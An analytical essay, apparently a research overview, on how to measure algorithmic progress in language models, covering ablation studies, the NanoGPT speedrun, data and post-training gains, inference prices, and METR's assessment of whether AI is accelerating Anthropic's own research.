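Sanderson and colleagues classify layer normalisation and rotary encoding as independent of compute, but the combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. If that decline continued, little of the gain would be left at the scale of current models. Two sizes are too few to tell whether it would continue, and the larger models may have been at an earlier stage of learning, because the team trained every model for 50,000 steps and the full-size model needs about 600,000 to converge.

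Multi-query and sparse attention, which make attention more efficient in different ways, did better in the larger model, as Sanderson and colleagues expected. But the sparse attention result conflicts with the paper's definition of a gain. The larger model with sparse attention reached a loss of 3.418, below the baseline's 3.542, so its gain should be above 1×, not the reported 0.96×.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

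Public training contests are another kind of experiment. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants compete to train a language model of about 124 million parameters to a loss of 3.28 on web text from the FineWeb dataset in the shortest time. They use one machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips and a fixed set of training data. According to *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026), which adapts the contest to older chips, the loss must be an average over exactly 10,485,760 tokens of held-out text.

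The contest began in May 2024 with a 45-minute run of llm.c, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that reproduces the smallest GPT-2 model. By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and reduced the time to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold improvement, as METR (2026) found in a review of the entries. The code for every record is public, so anyone can see what changed. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) lists the early records, including these:

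| Change | Time before | Time after | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned learning rate and rotary encoding | 45 min | 31.4 min | 1.43× |
| Muon, a new optimiser | 31.4 min | 24.9 min | 1.26× |
| Several architecture changes | 22.3 min | 15.2 min | 1.47× |
| Sharing Muon's extra work among the chips | 15.2 min | 13.1 min | 1.16× |
| Newer version of the PyTorch software | 13.1 min | 12.0 min | 1.09× |
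| Less precise numbers inside the network | 8.2 min | 7.8 min | 1.05× |

A 31-fold gain in 22 months is about 6.5× a year. Yet Hans Gundlach, using the same contest, estimates that the operations needed to train such a model fell by only 1.61× a year. The rates differ mainly because Gundlach counts from the release of GPT-2 in 2019, since the contest's starting recipe was essentially GPT-2's. Over seven years, 1.61× a year compounds to 28×.

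The longer period is more appropriate for most of the gain. METR found that the first 20 records, up to January 2025, came mostly from techniques that already existed elsewhere. Over the whole contest, imported ideas contributed 6.7×, adapted ideas 3.0×, and ideas invented by the contestants only 1.6×. Training time therefore fell rapidly at first because contestants applied several years of published research to an old recipe within a few months. A forecaster who used 6.5× a year as the pace of new discoveries would greatly overestimate it.

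Gundlach's 1.61× a year is also close to the 1.58× he derives from the LSTM and transformer experiments for models trained with about 10^18 FLOP. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because the experiments cover 2012 to 2023 and much of their gain comes from the switch to transformers, which happened before the speedrun's starting point. For 2019 to 2023, where both estimates apply, the experiments give a total gain of 2.85× and the speedrun rate gives 6.77×.

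### Fewer operations or faster ones

The contest measures training time, which can fall without any reduction in operations. In runs by Sanderson and colleagues, FlashAttention cut the larger model's training time from 484 to 320 minutes, but its compute-equivalent gain was 1.0×. FlashAttention performs nearly the same calculation but moves less data in the chips' memory.

Some speedrun records are of this kind. *Aster* (2026) describes an AI system that cut the record from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds by refining the low-level programs that run on the chips. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists rough savings of 19 seconds from changes to the model and its training and 9 seconds from engineering.

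Gundlach nevertheless estimates that savings other than fewer operations contributed only about 1.1× over the whole contest. This is a net figure, so it can be lower than the 1.33× that the last three changes in the table above multiply to. Some new methods make each operation slower, and engineers then win back the lost time. Muon, for instance, added work that a later record spread across the chips. The estimate also rests on rough operation counts that Gundlach obtained with the help of AI models.

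The starting program was also already fast. According to METR, Gundlach and Parker Whitfill agree that operations have fallen by about 1.6× to 1.7× a year since 2019, but differ on the total improvement. Whitfill estimates that training on fixed hardware became 707 times faster, while Gundlach estimates a 75-fold reduction in cost. Anyone using speedrun results to estimate algorithmic progress should therefore count operations where possible and report time separately. Prime Intellect, an AI company, has tested AI agents on a track for optimisers that avoids part of the problem by counting training steps instead of seconds, so faster code gives no advantage.

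### Tuning to the contest

Contestants have worked for almost two years on one model size, one dataset and one target loss, so some of their gains must be specific to that combination. METR judged that shallow and moderate ideas, such as adjusting a setting or adopting a new library, together produced about 21× of the 31×. One record came from lowering a limit on the model's output values from 30 to 15, a setting that may need retuning at another model size. The list of records also leaves out failed attempts, so it doesn't show how many adjustments people tried before one happened to work.

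Fixed overhead matters more as runs get shorter. *Speedrunning Relational Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026) reports a record of 306 seconds in a similar contest for models that learn from relational databases. Checking the model's performance took 183 of those seconds, and training took only 123. The model passed the target at its first scheduled check, before the learning rate had finished its initial rise. The contest could therefore no longer distinguish a recipe that reached the target just in time for this check from one that reached it much earlier.

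Some speedrun ideas work in much larger models. Developers have used Muon to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy as saying that many recent improvements to nanochat, his project for training GPT-2-level models cheaply, came from the speedrun. The contest also has a track for models of about 350 million parameters, where Gundlach finds similar but slightly smaller gains. These are still small models, and Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, has warned that some tricks are unlikely to scale.

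The fixed conditions also exclude the opposite kind of innovation, which helps large models a great deal but small ones little. A contestant who found an idea as important as the transformer might see no improvement at 124 million parameters and discard it. The NanoGPT Slowrun, a contest organised by Q Labs, instead fixes the amount of data and offers several compute budgets, from small to nearly unlimited. Contestants' approaches vary significantly with the budget.

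## Deciding what counts as progress: data, post-training, hardware tuning and the cost of running models

The speedrun rate of about 1.6× a year excludes gains from better training text, because every contestant uses the same text. The 3× a year that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 excludes post-training. The estimate for MIRI, 16× to 60×, includes both. Because these estimates count different things, a gap between them doesn't necessarily mean a disagreement about the speed of progress.

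The bookkeeping starts from what a training run costs:

cost = operations needed ÷ (peak operations per dollar × share of the peak achieved)

Better algorithms and better data reduce the number of operations needed for training, and only this reduction counts as algorithmic progress when the term means needing less training compute. Cheaper or faster chips raise the peak number of operations per dollar. Engineers raise utilisation, the share of that peak achieved, by keeping the chips busier. Each gain must be counted under only one of these three quantities to avoid double counting.

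### Data

Beren Millidge thinks most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), he compares Alibaba's Qwen3 with Meta's older Llama 2. The two have almost the same architecture and training setup, but Qwen3 is far more capable. Llama 2 was trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3's training data included huge amounts of synthetic maths, code and multiple-choice questions aimed at the skills that benchmarks test. Millidge also cites the revenues of two data-labelling companies, Scale AI and Surge AI. Each brings in around $1 billion, most of it, as far as he can tell, from big AI laboratories.

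Millidge admits that he offers no detailed evidence. Laboratories' spending on data shows that they value it, but not how much compute it saves. He suggests testing this directly by training old and new recipes on old and new data with the same compute.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website in 2026, comes close to that test. The experimenters picked one public training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on combinations of the two, with up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests. The compute savings at the largest budget were:

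| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain per year | Gain over six years |
|---|---|---|
| New recipe | 1.24× | 3.7× |
| New data | 1.51× | 12× |
| Both, if the separate gains multiplied | 1.87× | 44× |
| Both, measured together | 1.57× | 15× |

Data clearly contributed more than recipes here, but the measured joint gain of 15× is only a third of the product of the two separate gains. The experimenters call the two kinds of gain mostly independent because adding a recipe effect to a data effect explains 88% of the variation in scores at one compute budget. Adding effects on scores doesn't imply that the compute savings multiply, so the measured 15× is the figure to use for the total.

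The result may not hold for large models. Small models have little capacity, so careful filtering helps them a lot, whereas a large model may learn more from a bigger collection of lower average quality. The experimenters also suspect that newer recipes were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, which a small experiment can't detect. Which data is better also depends on the test. The Pile, a collection that adds research papers, code and legal opinions to web text, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because OLMES consists largely of questions in ordinary English prose.

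Hans Gundlach partly disagrees with Millidge. He cites Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of the largest GPT-2 model, which matched the original on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, after training on fewer than 30 billion tokens of educational web pages. OpenAI trained the original on about 100 billion tokens, but probably by repeating a much smaller collection about ten times. Gundlach therefore credits much of the saving to how developers use data and only about 2× to 4× to its quality. He finds Millidge's view more convincing for specialised tests such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems.

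Repeated data can't explain much of the 12× in the newer experiment. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^19 FLOP needs about 6 billion tokens, fewer than the roughly 9 billion in OpenWebText. The remaining disagreement is probably about which test and which model size matter.

The choice of test also determines whether an estimate already includes improvements in training data. Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate of 3× a year is based on loss on fixed texts. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes, who says he has no experience of training language models, argues that better training data lowers this kind of loss only slightly but raises benchmark scores a lot. If so, an analyst could reasonably add a factor for data to the 3× rate, but adding one to a rate calculated from benchmark scores would count the same gain twice.

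Some gains could be credited to either algorithms or data. A program that filters web pages, for example, is an algorithm that produces training data. A commenter on Byrnes's post cites AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that produced its own training data by playing against itself. The label doesn't affect the total amount of progress as long as each gain is counted once. It matters more for forecasts, because the gains from filtering the same stock of web pages eventually run out.

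### Post-training

Davidson and colleagues estimated the gains from individual techniques by looking for cases in which an improved model beat a larger one without the improvement. Toolformer, for example, is a model of 6.7 billion parameters that can call on a calculator, a search engine and other tools. On several tests it beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those tests is more than 20×. Some of their other results:

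| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | over 20× on factual, maths and date questions | 0.1% | unchanged |
| WebGPT, which uses a web browser | over 13× on one question-answering test | 0.01% | unchanged |
| Asking the model to think step by step | over 9× on many tests | none | 10× |
| Picking the best of 100 answers with a second model | over 26× on one maths test | 0.05% | 200× |
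| InstructGPT, tuned on human preferences | over 3,900× at following instructions, none on many language tests | 0.3% | unchanged |

Epoch AI summarises the usual gain as 5× to 30× per technique. These figures are rough because Davidson and colleagues took every result from other papers. They also don't know how large the gains are when techniques are combined. For example, tool use and step-by-step prompting may help with the same questions, and if a model already answers a question correctly with one, adding the other can't improve its score on that question.

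Reasoning training has a broader effect. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg fitted a curve relating training compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's GPT models. They used it to estimate the training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, its likely reasoning counterpart, as a multiple of what GPT-4o actually used. The multiple was about 9× on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Across other benchmarks and model pairs, it ranged from about 1× to 100×, with a central estimate of around 10×.

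About half of this gain came from letting the model think longer when it answers, judging by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run with or without extended thinking. Half is measured on a log scale, so if the total gain were 10×, training and longer thinking would each contribute about 3×. With extended thinking, the model wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens. The calculation assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with only reasoning training added, which Ho and Berg find plausible but can't confirm.

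A gain that depends on longer answers replaces training compute with compute used to run the model, so an account should report both. It should also include post-training compute in the total, since this was once negligible but no longer is. None of these multiples is an annual rate. The switch to reasoning models happened once, so a forecaster who applies 10× to every future year is assuming an equally important discovery each year. Epoch AI lists only one published annual rate for post-training, an informal estimate of 3× in Anthropic's safety policy, which gives no reasoning for it.

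### Hardware tuning

Hardware tuning means making the same calculation run faster on the same chips, for example by dividing it among them more evenly or moving less data through memory. Byrnes guesses that this might make a careless first version 20 times faster, and perhaps triple the speed of one that engineers have already spent months improving. But these gains can't keep compounding for years, because a chip can't run at more than 100% of its capacity. Using less precise numbers also speeds up the calculation, but that gain is limited too, because each number needs at least one bit.

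A commenter on his post collected utilisation figures that developers had published. NVIDIA's Megatron-LM reached 30% on a single chip in 2019, Google's PaLM 46% on about 6,000 chips in 2022, Meta's Llama 3.1 38–43% on 16,000 in 2024, and Llama 4 39% on 32,000 in 2025. Larger clusters lose more time to communication, so engineers must have made large improvements just to keep utilisation steady. Those improvements made larger training runs possible, so the growth of training compute already includes their effect.

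Byrnes gives an example of double counting. Suppose a developer doubles its number of chips, and utilisation falls from 60% to 40% because the chips spend more time waiting for one another. Its engineers then bring utilisation back to 60%. The developer can now perform twice as many operations a day as before, and the compute figures already include this increase. If someone also credits the engineers with 1.5× algorithmic progress, effective compute appears to have tripled.

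Lower precision causes a similar problem. When a new chip processes less precise numbers faster and engineers adapt the training program to use them, the saving can count as hardware progress or algorithmic progress, but not both.

Whether hardware tuning affects a measurement of algorithmic progress depends on how the analyst estimates compute. The formula 6 × parameters × tokens counts only the operations the model needs, so tuning doesn't change it. Multiplying chip-hours by the chips' peak speed without adjusting for utilisation makes a better-tuned run appear to use fewer operations, because it takes fewer chip-hours.

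### One example in two accounts: the cost of reproducing GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for a week, which comes to about $43,000 at $8 per chip-hour. In early 2026, Karpathy's nanochat reached the same level on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests after three hours on eight H100 chips, for $73. The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years. Gundlach did a similar calculation, using $50,000 as the original cost and $672 as the cost of an earlier reproduction by Karpathy in 2024.

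| Source of the saving | Byrnes, 2019–2026 | Gundlach, 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | 10× |
| Fewer operations | 40× (5× algorithms, 8× data) | 3× (better data, fewer repeated passes) |
| Hardware tuning | 2.5× | about 2.25× |
| Total | 600× | about 70× |

Most of these entries are guesses. Byrnes calculated only the hardware factor, from a trend of 30% more operations per dollar each year (1.3^7 ≈ 6). He chose the other three to make the product 600, and says only that the truth might be "something like" this. A split of 10× for algorithms and 4× for data would fit equally well. Karpathy published nanochat's code, so someone could measure the data factor by training the model on text like GPT-2's, but Byrnes did not.

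Gundlach calculates the tuning factor by dividing the total by the other two factors, so all of their errors carry over into it. OpenAI never said how many passes GPT-2 made over its training text, so Gundlach assumes ten. Twenty passes would imply that tuning had made training less efficient since 2019, which is hard to believe. He thinks the operation count could be off by a factor of about three in either direction.

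Gundlach and Byrnes disagree even about hardware, which should be the easiest part to measure. Gundlach compares the list prices and peak speeds of the two chips and gets an improvement of about 11×, which he rounds to 10×. At Byrnes's rate of 30% a year, hardware would improve only 3.7× in five years, which would raise Gundlach's remainder to more than 6×.

Even if Byrnes's split is right, it supports very different annual rates depending on what one includes:

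| What the rate includes | Total fall | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 600× | 2.5× |
| Everything except hardware | 100× | 1.9× |
| Algorithms and data | 40× | 1.7× |
| Algorithms alone | 5× | 1.3× |

### The cost of running models

The price of using a model is separate from training efficiency, and it can fall while training compute rises. Developers often train a small model on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends. This takes more training compute than needed to reach the same performance, but the smaller model is cheaper to run. A fall in running costs should therefore never be multiplied into a rate of progress in training efficiency.

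Most price comparisons use the price per token. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that this price fell 600-fold, from $60 per million tokens for GPT-3 in June 2020 to $0.10 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025, or about 4× a year. The newer model is also much better, so the price of a fixed level of ability fell faster. In an analysis for Epoch AI, Cottier and colleagues tracked the price of the cheapest model that reached a given benchmark score and found that it fell by 9× to 900× a year, depending on the score.

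But buyers pay for answers, and reasoning models write many more tokens per answer. If the price per token falls tenfold and the model uses five times as many tokens, an answer costs only half as much as before. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark. They used prices from April 2024 to late 2025 and related cost to score and date, keeping only models that improved on earlier ones in price or accuracy. The annual falls, with 90% intervals, were:

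| Benchmark | All models | Open-weight models | Open-weight, after removing cheaper hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3× (2.4–11.5×) | 4.6× (2.2–9.6×) | 3.2× (1.5–6.8×) |
| Mock AIME (mathematics) | 11.7× (5.3–26×) | 4.7× (1.9–11×) | 3.3× (1.4–7.9×) |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 4.7× (0.7–32×) | no data | no data |

The open-weight column is meant to remove changes in profit margins, since any company can offer an open-weight model and competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. After the hardware correction, the price falls by about 3× a year, which Gundlach and colleagues interpret as algorithmic progress in running models. The estimate depends heavily on which models they include. With every open-weight model included, the hardware-adjusted price of a given GPQA Diamond score did not fall (0.85×, interval 0.4× to 1.7×).

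The similarity to the 3× figure for training is a coincidence. Byrnes attributes most of the fall in running costs to distillation, since small models improve whenever their teacher models do. A commenter replied that distillation should give a single jump, after which small and large models improve at the same pace. Byrnes answered that a better teacher lets a developer reach the same score with a smaller student, so the price of reaching that score keeps falling. His answer seems right for a fixed score, but it doesn't show how much of the fall comes from distillation.

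In 2026, researchers reached different conclusions about the price per completed task. Emberson and Roodman estimate that it has fallen by a factor of about 13 a year since 2023, based on the cheapest way to reach a given result across models, reasoning settings and token budgets. Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) finds that its data do not establish any fall after adjusting for quality. In his price index for the whole market, even the price per token fell only about 40% a year, a factor of 1.7, between January 2025 and July 2026.

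Zhu's result does not refute Emberson and Roodman's 13× estimate, and Zhu himself says it cannot test that estimate. His token counts come from a single measurement in mid-2026, which he applied to all earlier months, and his series covers only 14 of the 87 models on their cost frontier. The two results also measure different things, because a buyer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model saves much more than the average listed price suggests. A bet on the cost of a task therefore has to specify whether it uses the price of the cheapest adequate model or the average listed price.

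### Amodei's 4× a year

In a 2025 essay, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, describes innovations as "compute multipliers", where a multiplier of 2 halves the dollar cost of a given result. He writes that leading companies regularly find small multipliers of about 1.2×, sometimes medium ones of about 2×, and occasionally very large ones of about 10×. He cites an earlier rate of 1.68× a year from a 2020 paper by his team, which matches the 16-month halving time that Hernandez and Brown found for image classifiers. He guesses that the rate is now about 4× a year, a figure that is often quoted.

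According to DatacenterDynamics' *Anthropic CEO downplays DeepSeek models calls for more chip sanctions*, Amodei used this rate to argue that DeepSeek-V3 was not unusual. He expected a year of normal progress to make a model as good as the leading American ones three to four times cheaper. He put DeepSeek-V3 about 2× behind those models on the scaling curve, so a training cost eight times lower than theirs would be on trend.

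Byrnes doesn't believe the figure. He takes it to imply a total gain of at least 3,000× over seven years of transformers, but excluding the transformer itself, he can find only about 10× from architectures, optimisers and similar changes since 2018. He suspects that Amodei includes tuning that only keeps utilisation steady or adapts programs to new chips, which would count some growth in compute twice.

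Commenters pointed out that Amodei gave 4× as the current rate, not an average for the past seven years. Some readers had always assumed that compute multipliers include better data. Another commenter listed 15 innovations that Byrnes's main source, the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, had not tested. He estimated that one of them, the Muon optimiser, gave about 2×. Gundlach replied that his study covered only the period up to mid-2023 and deliberately left out later methods. After this discussion, Byrnes raised his estimate from 3–5× to 10×.

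Much of the dispute disappears once both sides count the same things. Amodei says that new hardware has the same effect as an algorithmic improvement and that the older estimate of 1.68× a year left hardware out, which suggests that his 4× includes it. If the rate rose steadily from 1.68× to 4× over seven years, the total improvement would be about 800×. Byrnes's account of GPT-2 comes to 600× over seven years, with hardware and data included. The two cases involve very different models, so the similar totals are weak evidence, but 4× a year is not absurd as a rate for the cost of training, though it is too high for algorithms alone. Anyone who multiplies it by a separate estimate of hardware progress is probably counting hardware twice, whether or not Amodei did so.

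### Yearly gains that do not multiply

Byrnes's 3,000× figure also depends on multipliers from different years compounding. Suppose better training data makes a given maths score ten times cheaper to reach one year, a given coding score ten times cheaper the next, and a given translation score ten times cheaper the year after. Each year brings a 10× gain, but no ability has become 1,000× cheaper. InstructGPT is an extreme case, with a gain of more than 3,900× on one kind of task and no gain on many others.

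Gains can also be temporary. A data filter that helps a small model may be useless for a large one that needs all the text it can get, and training aimed at a benchmark loses its value when people stop using that benchmark. Better hardware price-performance, by contrast, makes operations cheaper for every model.

Many innovations last, including the transformer and the Chinchilla rule, so compounding still has some use despite the objection. Given the objection, though, a total for several years should come from comparing the first and last methods directly on one test, as in the GPT-2 example. Where researchers have tested combined changes this way, the total gain has been smaller than the product of the individual gains.

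### Ho's overall judgement

Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's newsletter is that algorithmic progress is about 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. The estimate counts data as well as algorithms, and it covers all training compute, including post-training. It excludes hardware and the price of running models. Like most estimates, it may include savings from distillation.

Ho thinks the evidence is low-quality but consistent. Record-setting models and statistical fits both suggest several-fold savings each year, and he doubts that this is a coincidence. Amodei's figure, OpenAI's comparison of image classifiers, and the comparison between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b also seem to him to fit this rate. The existing estimates miss part of the gain from post-training, where much of the recent progress has happened. Benchmark tuning makes him only slightly more sceptical of fast rates, because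 models carry over some of what they learn to other tasks.

He is less sure what produces the gains. Better data and innovations that save more at larger scale both seem important to him, though he is not convinced that either explanation works quantitatively. Capabilities kept improving over the past year without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does.

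The agreement among the estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them use the same compute figures from Epoch AI and Amodei's probably includes hardware. Ho also says that his numbers might change from day to day. The 10× figure is still the most useful single estimate of the total, provided that forecasters don't add a separate factor for data or reasoning training, which it already includes.

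## Testing whether progress is speeding up, and whether AI is the cause

Anthropic and OpenAI now use their own models to write code, run experiments and analyse results. If this makes their next models improve faster, those models could speed up research further, and forecasts based on past rates would underestimate progress.

Arguments about whether AI is speeding up its own progress often confuse three questions: whether AI companies produce more (code or experiments, say), whether their models improve faster than before, and whether AI is the reason. A company's staff might write eight times as much code while its models improve at the same pace, because most of the new code tests ideas that fail. If its models do improve faster, the reason might be that it hired more researchers or found a better training method.

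Models can keep improving without progress speeding up. If the compute needed to reach a fixed capability falls threefold every year, progress is steady. It accelerates only if the yearly factor rises, for example from 3× to 5×.

### More code and more productive staff

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors added 8× as much code per day to its shared codebase as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR argues that coding agents alone must therefore have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. He assumes the new code is as good and concise as the old, and notes that others at METR disagree with him.

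The conclusion depends on how well extra code can substitute for researchers' other work. Suppose coding used to take half of their time. If research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding could at most double the output of both, so most of an eightfold increase in code would be surplus. If extra code can partly replace other work, the same increase might yield √8, or about 2.8, times as much research. A commenter on Kwa's post describes something closer to the surplus case, saying that programmers can test more product ideas but find good ones about as often as before.

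Staff estimates of their own productivity are higher still. Anthropic employees using its best internal model in October 2026 thought it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considers these estimates very weak evidence because employees gave them with little effort in informal polls, and because one person's gain is not a gain for the whole company (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

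Even if the figure of 12 were accurate, progress would speed up by less than that, because research also needs chips for experiments. If staff work accounts for a third of research effort and everything else stays the same, total effort rises by a factor of 12^(1/3), or about 2.3.

Anthropic also publishes an index of how its research work is divided between people and Claude. As Ramez Naam describes it in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, AI collaborates on or leads more than 90% of research tasks and completes none autonomously. The index is useful for tracking automation, but it doesn't measure speed, because Claude could lead most tasks without any of them finishing sooner.

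### Whether the rate has changed

One way to test for acceleration is to fit both a steady trend and one with a changing slope to past data, then see which better predicts data left out of the fit. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this for four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. Epoch AI attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, a new kind of model. The result supports a higher rate of progress but does not suggest that AI systems doing research caused it.

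Gains from scaling up reinforcement learning may slow down. METR first found that time horizons were doubling every seven months, or growing about 3.3× a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's update of early 2026, puts the newer pace at about 10× a year. It predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute spending and its share can no longer rise as quickly.

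There is also a limit to the time horizons a test can measure. If a model completes nearly every task, its horizon could be slightly or vastly longer than the longest task. METR added longer tasks in the update, but the problem returns as models improve. It most affects the newest models, which are the ones that matter for detecting a recent acceleration.

A total can accelerate even when none of its parts does. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2× in 2024, 4.7× in 2025 and at an annualised 8× in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3–4× a year and Anthropic's about 10×. As Anthropic's share of the total rose, overall growth moved towards 10× without either company needing to grow faster. Capability trends can have the same problem if the lead passes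 from a company that improves its models slowly to one that improves them faster.

The most detailed test of a single company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewing its researchers. They measured progress by scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

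Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports how the figure changes with the analysis. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives an earlier estimate from a system card, the technical report Anthropic publishes with a model.

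| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | at least 1.5× |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7× |
| METR, with newer unreleased models | 1.9× (1.5–2.8×) |
| METR, across different analysis choices | 1.1–2.9× |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2× (roughly 1.3–3×) |

The lower figure for all developers has at least two possible explanations. The data may understate Anthropic's earlier progress, which would exaggerate its later acceleration, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. METR also warns that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, and that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check.

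A single jump can also be mistaken for a faster rate of progress. Mowshowitz acknowledges that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see one large step at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. This reading is much harder to defend when the internal models are included, because scores kept rising quickly after the step.

Repeating the test with internal models can introduce a dating error. A company usually finishes training a model some time before releasing it. If an analyst dates older models by release and new internal ones by the end of training, the recent gains will seem to have taken less time than they did. With a three-month gap, a year of ordinary progress would appear to have taken nine months, an apparent acceleration of 1.33×.

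### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Luisa Rodriguez explains METR's view that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it considers this figure very uncertain.

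The 80% matters because Anthropic has committed to stronger security and closer monitoring of its own AI development by the time AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. If the total pace is 2× and AI supplies 80% of the increase, the pace without AI's help would be 1.2× and AI adds 0.8 years of progress per year, slightly less than the full extra year in Anthropic's commitment. For AI alone to add a full year, the total pace would have to reach 2.25× (1 + 1/0.8), which is well within METR's range.

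In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the same risk report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

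The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has probably already crossed its threshold, and the published evidence can't rule this out. A yes-or-no statement about the threshold is much less informative here than the estimate with its range.

Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agrees with many of METR's conclusions but says it is hard to tell exactly how much AI is speeding up the company's research. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defends the redactions by saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help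 other developers go faster. That may be a good reason to withhold the evidence, but it means outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

The assessment still had a large effect on forecasters. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz says several of them moved to shorter timelines, and asks why they had needed METR to confirm what the companies were already saying. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speedup of only 1.15× to 1.3× in 2026. METR's range starts at about 1.3×, so even without the redacted parts, its result is considerable evidence to someone who held that view.

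Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI has since published how the perplexity of its models, measured after the main training run, has improved over time. OpenAI has proposed this as a shared measure of the pace of progress. Perplexity is another way of expressing how badly a model predicts text. If several companies published it for the same text, outsiders could compare their progress without relying on benchmark scores. But it would miss most gains from post-training, and it could not show whether AI caused a change.

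### When the feedback loop could sustain itself

An acceleration caused by AI need not keep going by itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a September 2026 paper led by Tom Cunningham of METR, calls an acceleration self-sustaining if progress would keep speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as staff and training compute. Anthropic's inputs have been growing, so a doubled pace there doesn't meet this definition.

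The paper describes a loop in which better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. The strength of the loop is the product of three numbers:

loop strength = return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithms

The feedback loop makes progress speed up only if its strength is above 1. Each round of improvement then adds more than the one before, until something weakens the loop. At a strength of 0.5, a 10% improvement in algorithms eventually leads to a further 5%, then 2.5%, and the total levels off at about 20%.

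The return to research is where the measured rate of algorithmic progress enters. It compares how fast algorithms improved with how fast research effort grew. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both tripled each year:

return to research = log(3) / log(3) = 1

They estimate how capability responds to algorithms from the relation between training compute and the Epoch Capabilities Index. An e-fold (2.7×) increase in compute adds about 6.5 points, and they assume that the same increase in algorithmic efficiency adds as much. The loop's gain therefore reaches 1 if each additional index point raises research effort by about 1/6.5, or 15%.

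The remaining number is the hardest to measure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic staff later reported a 4× gain from Claude Mythos Preview. Spread over 16 points, that is

log(4) / 16 ≈ 0.087

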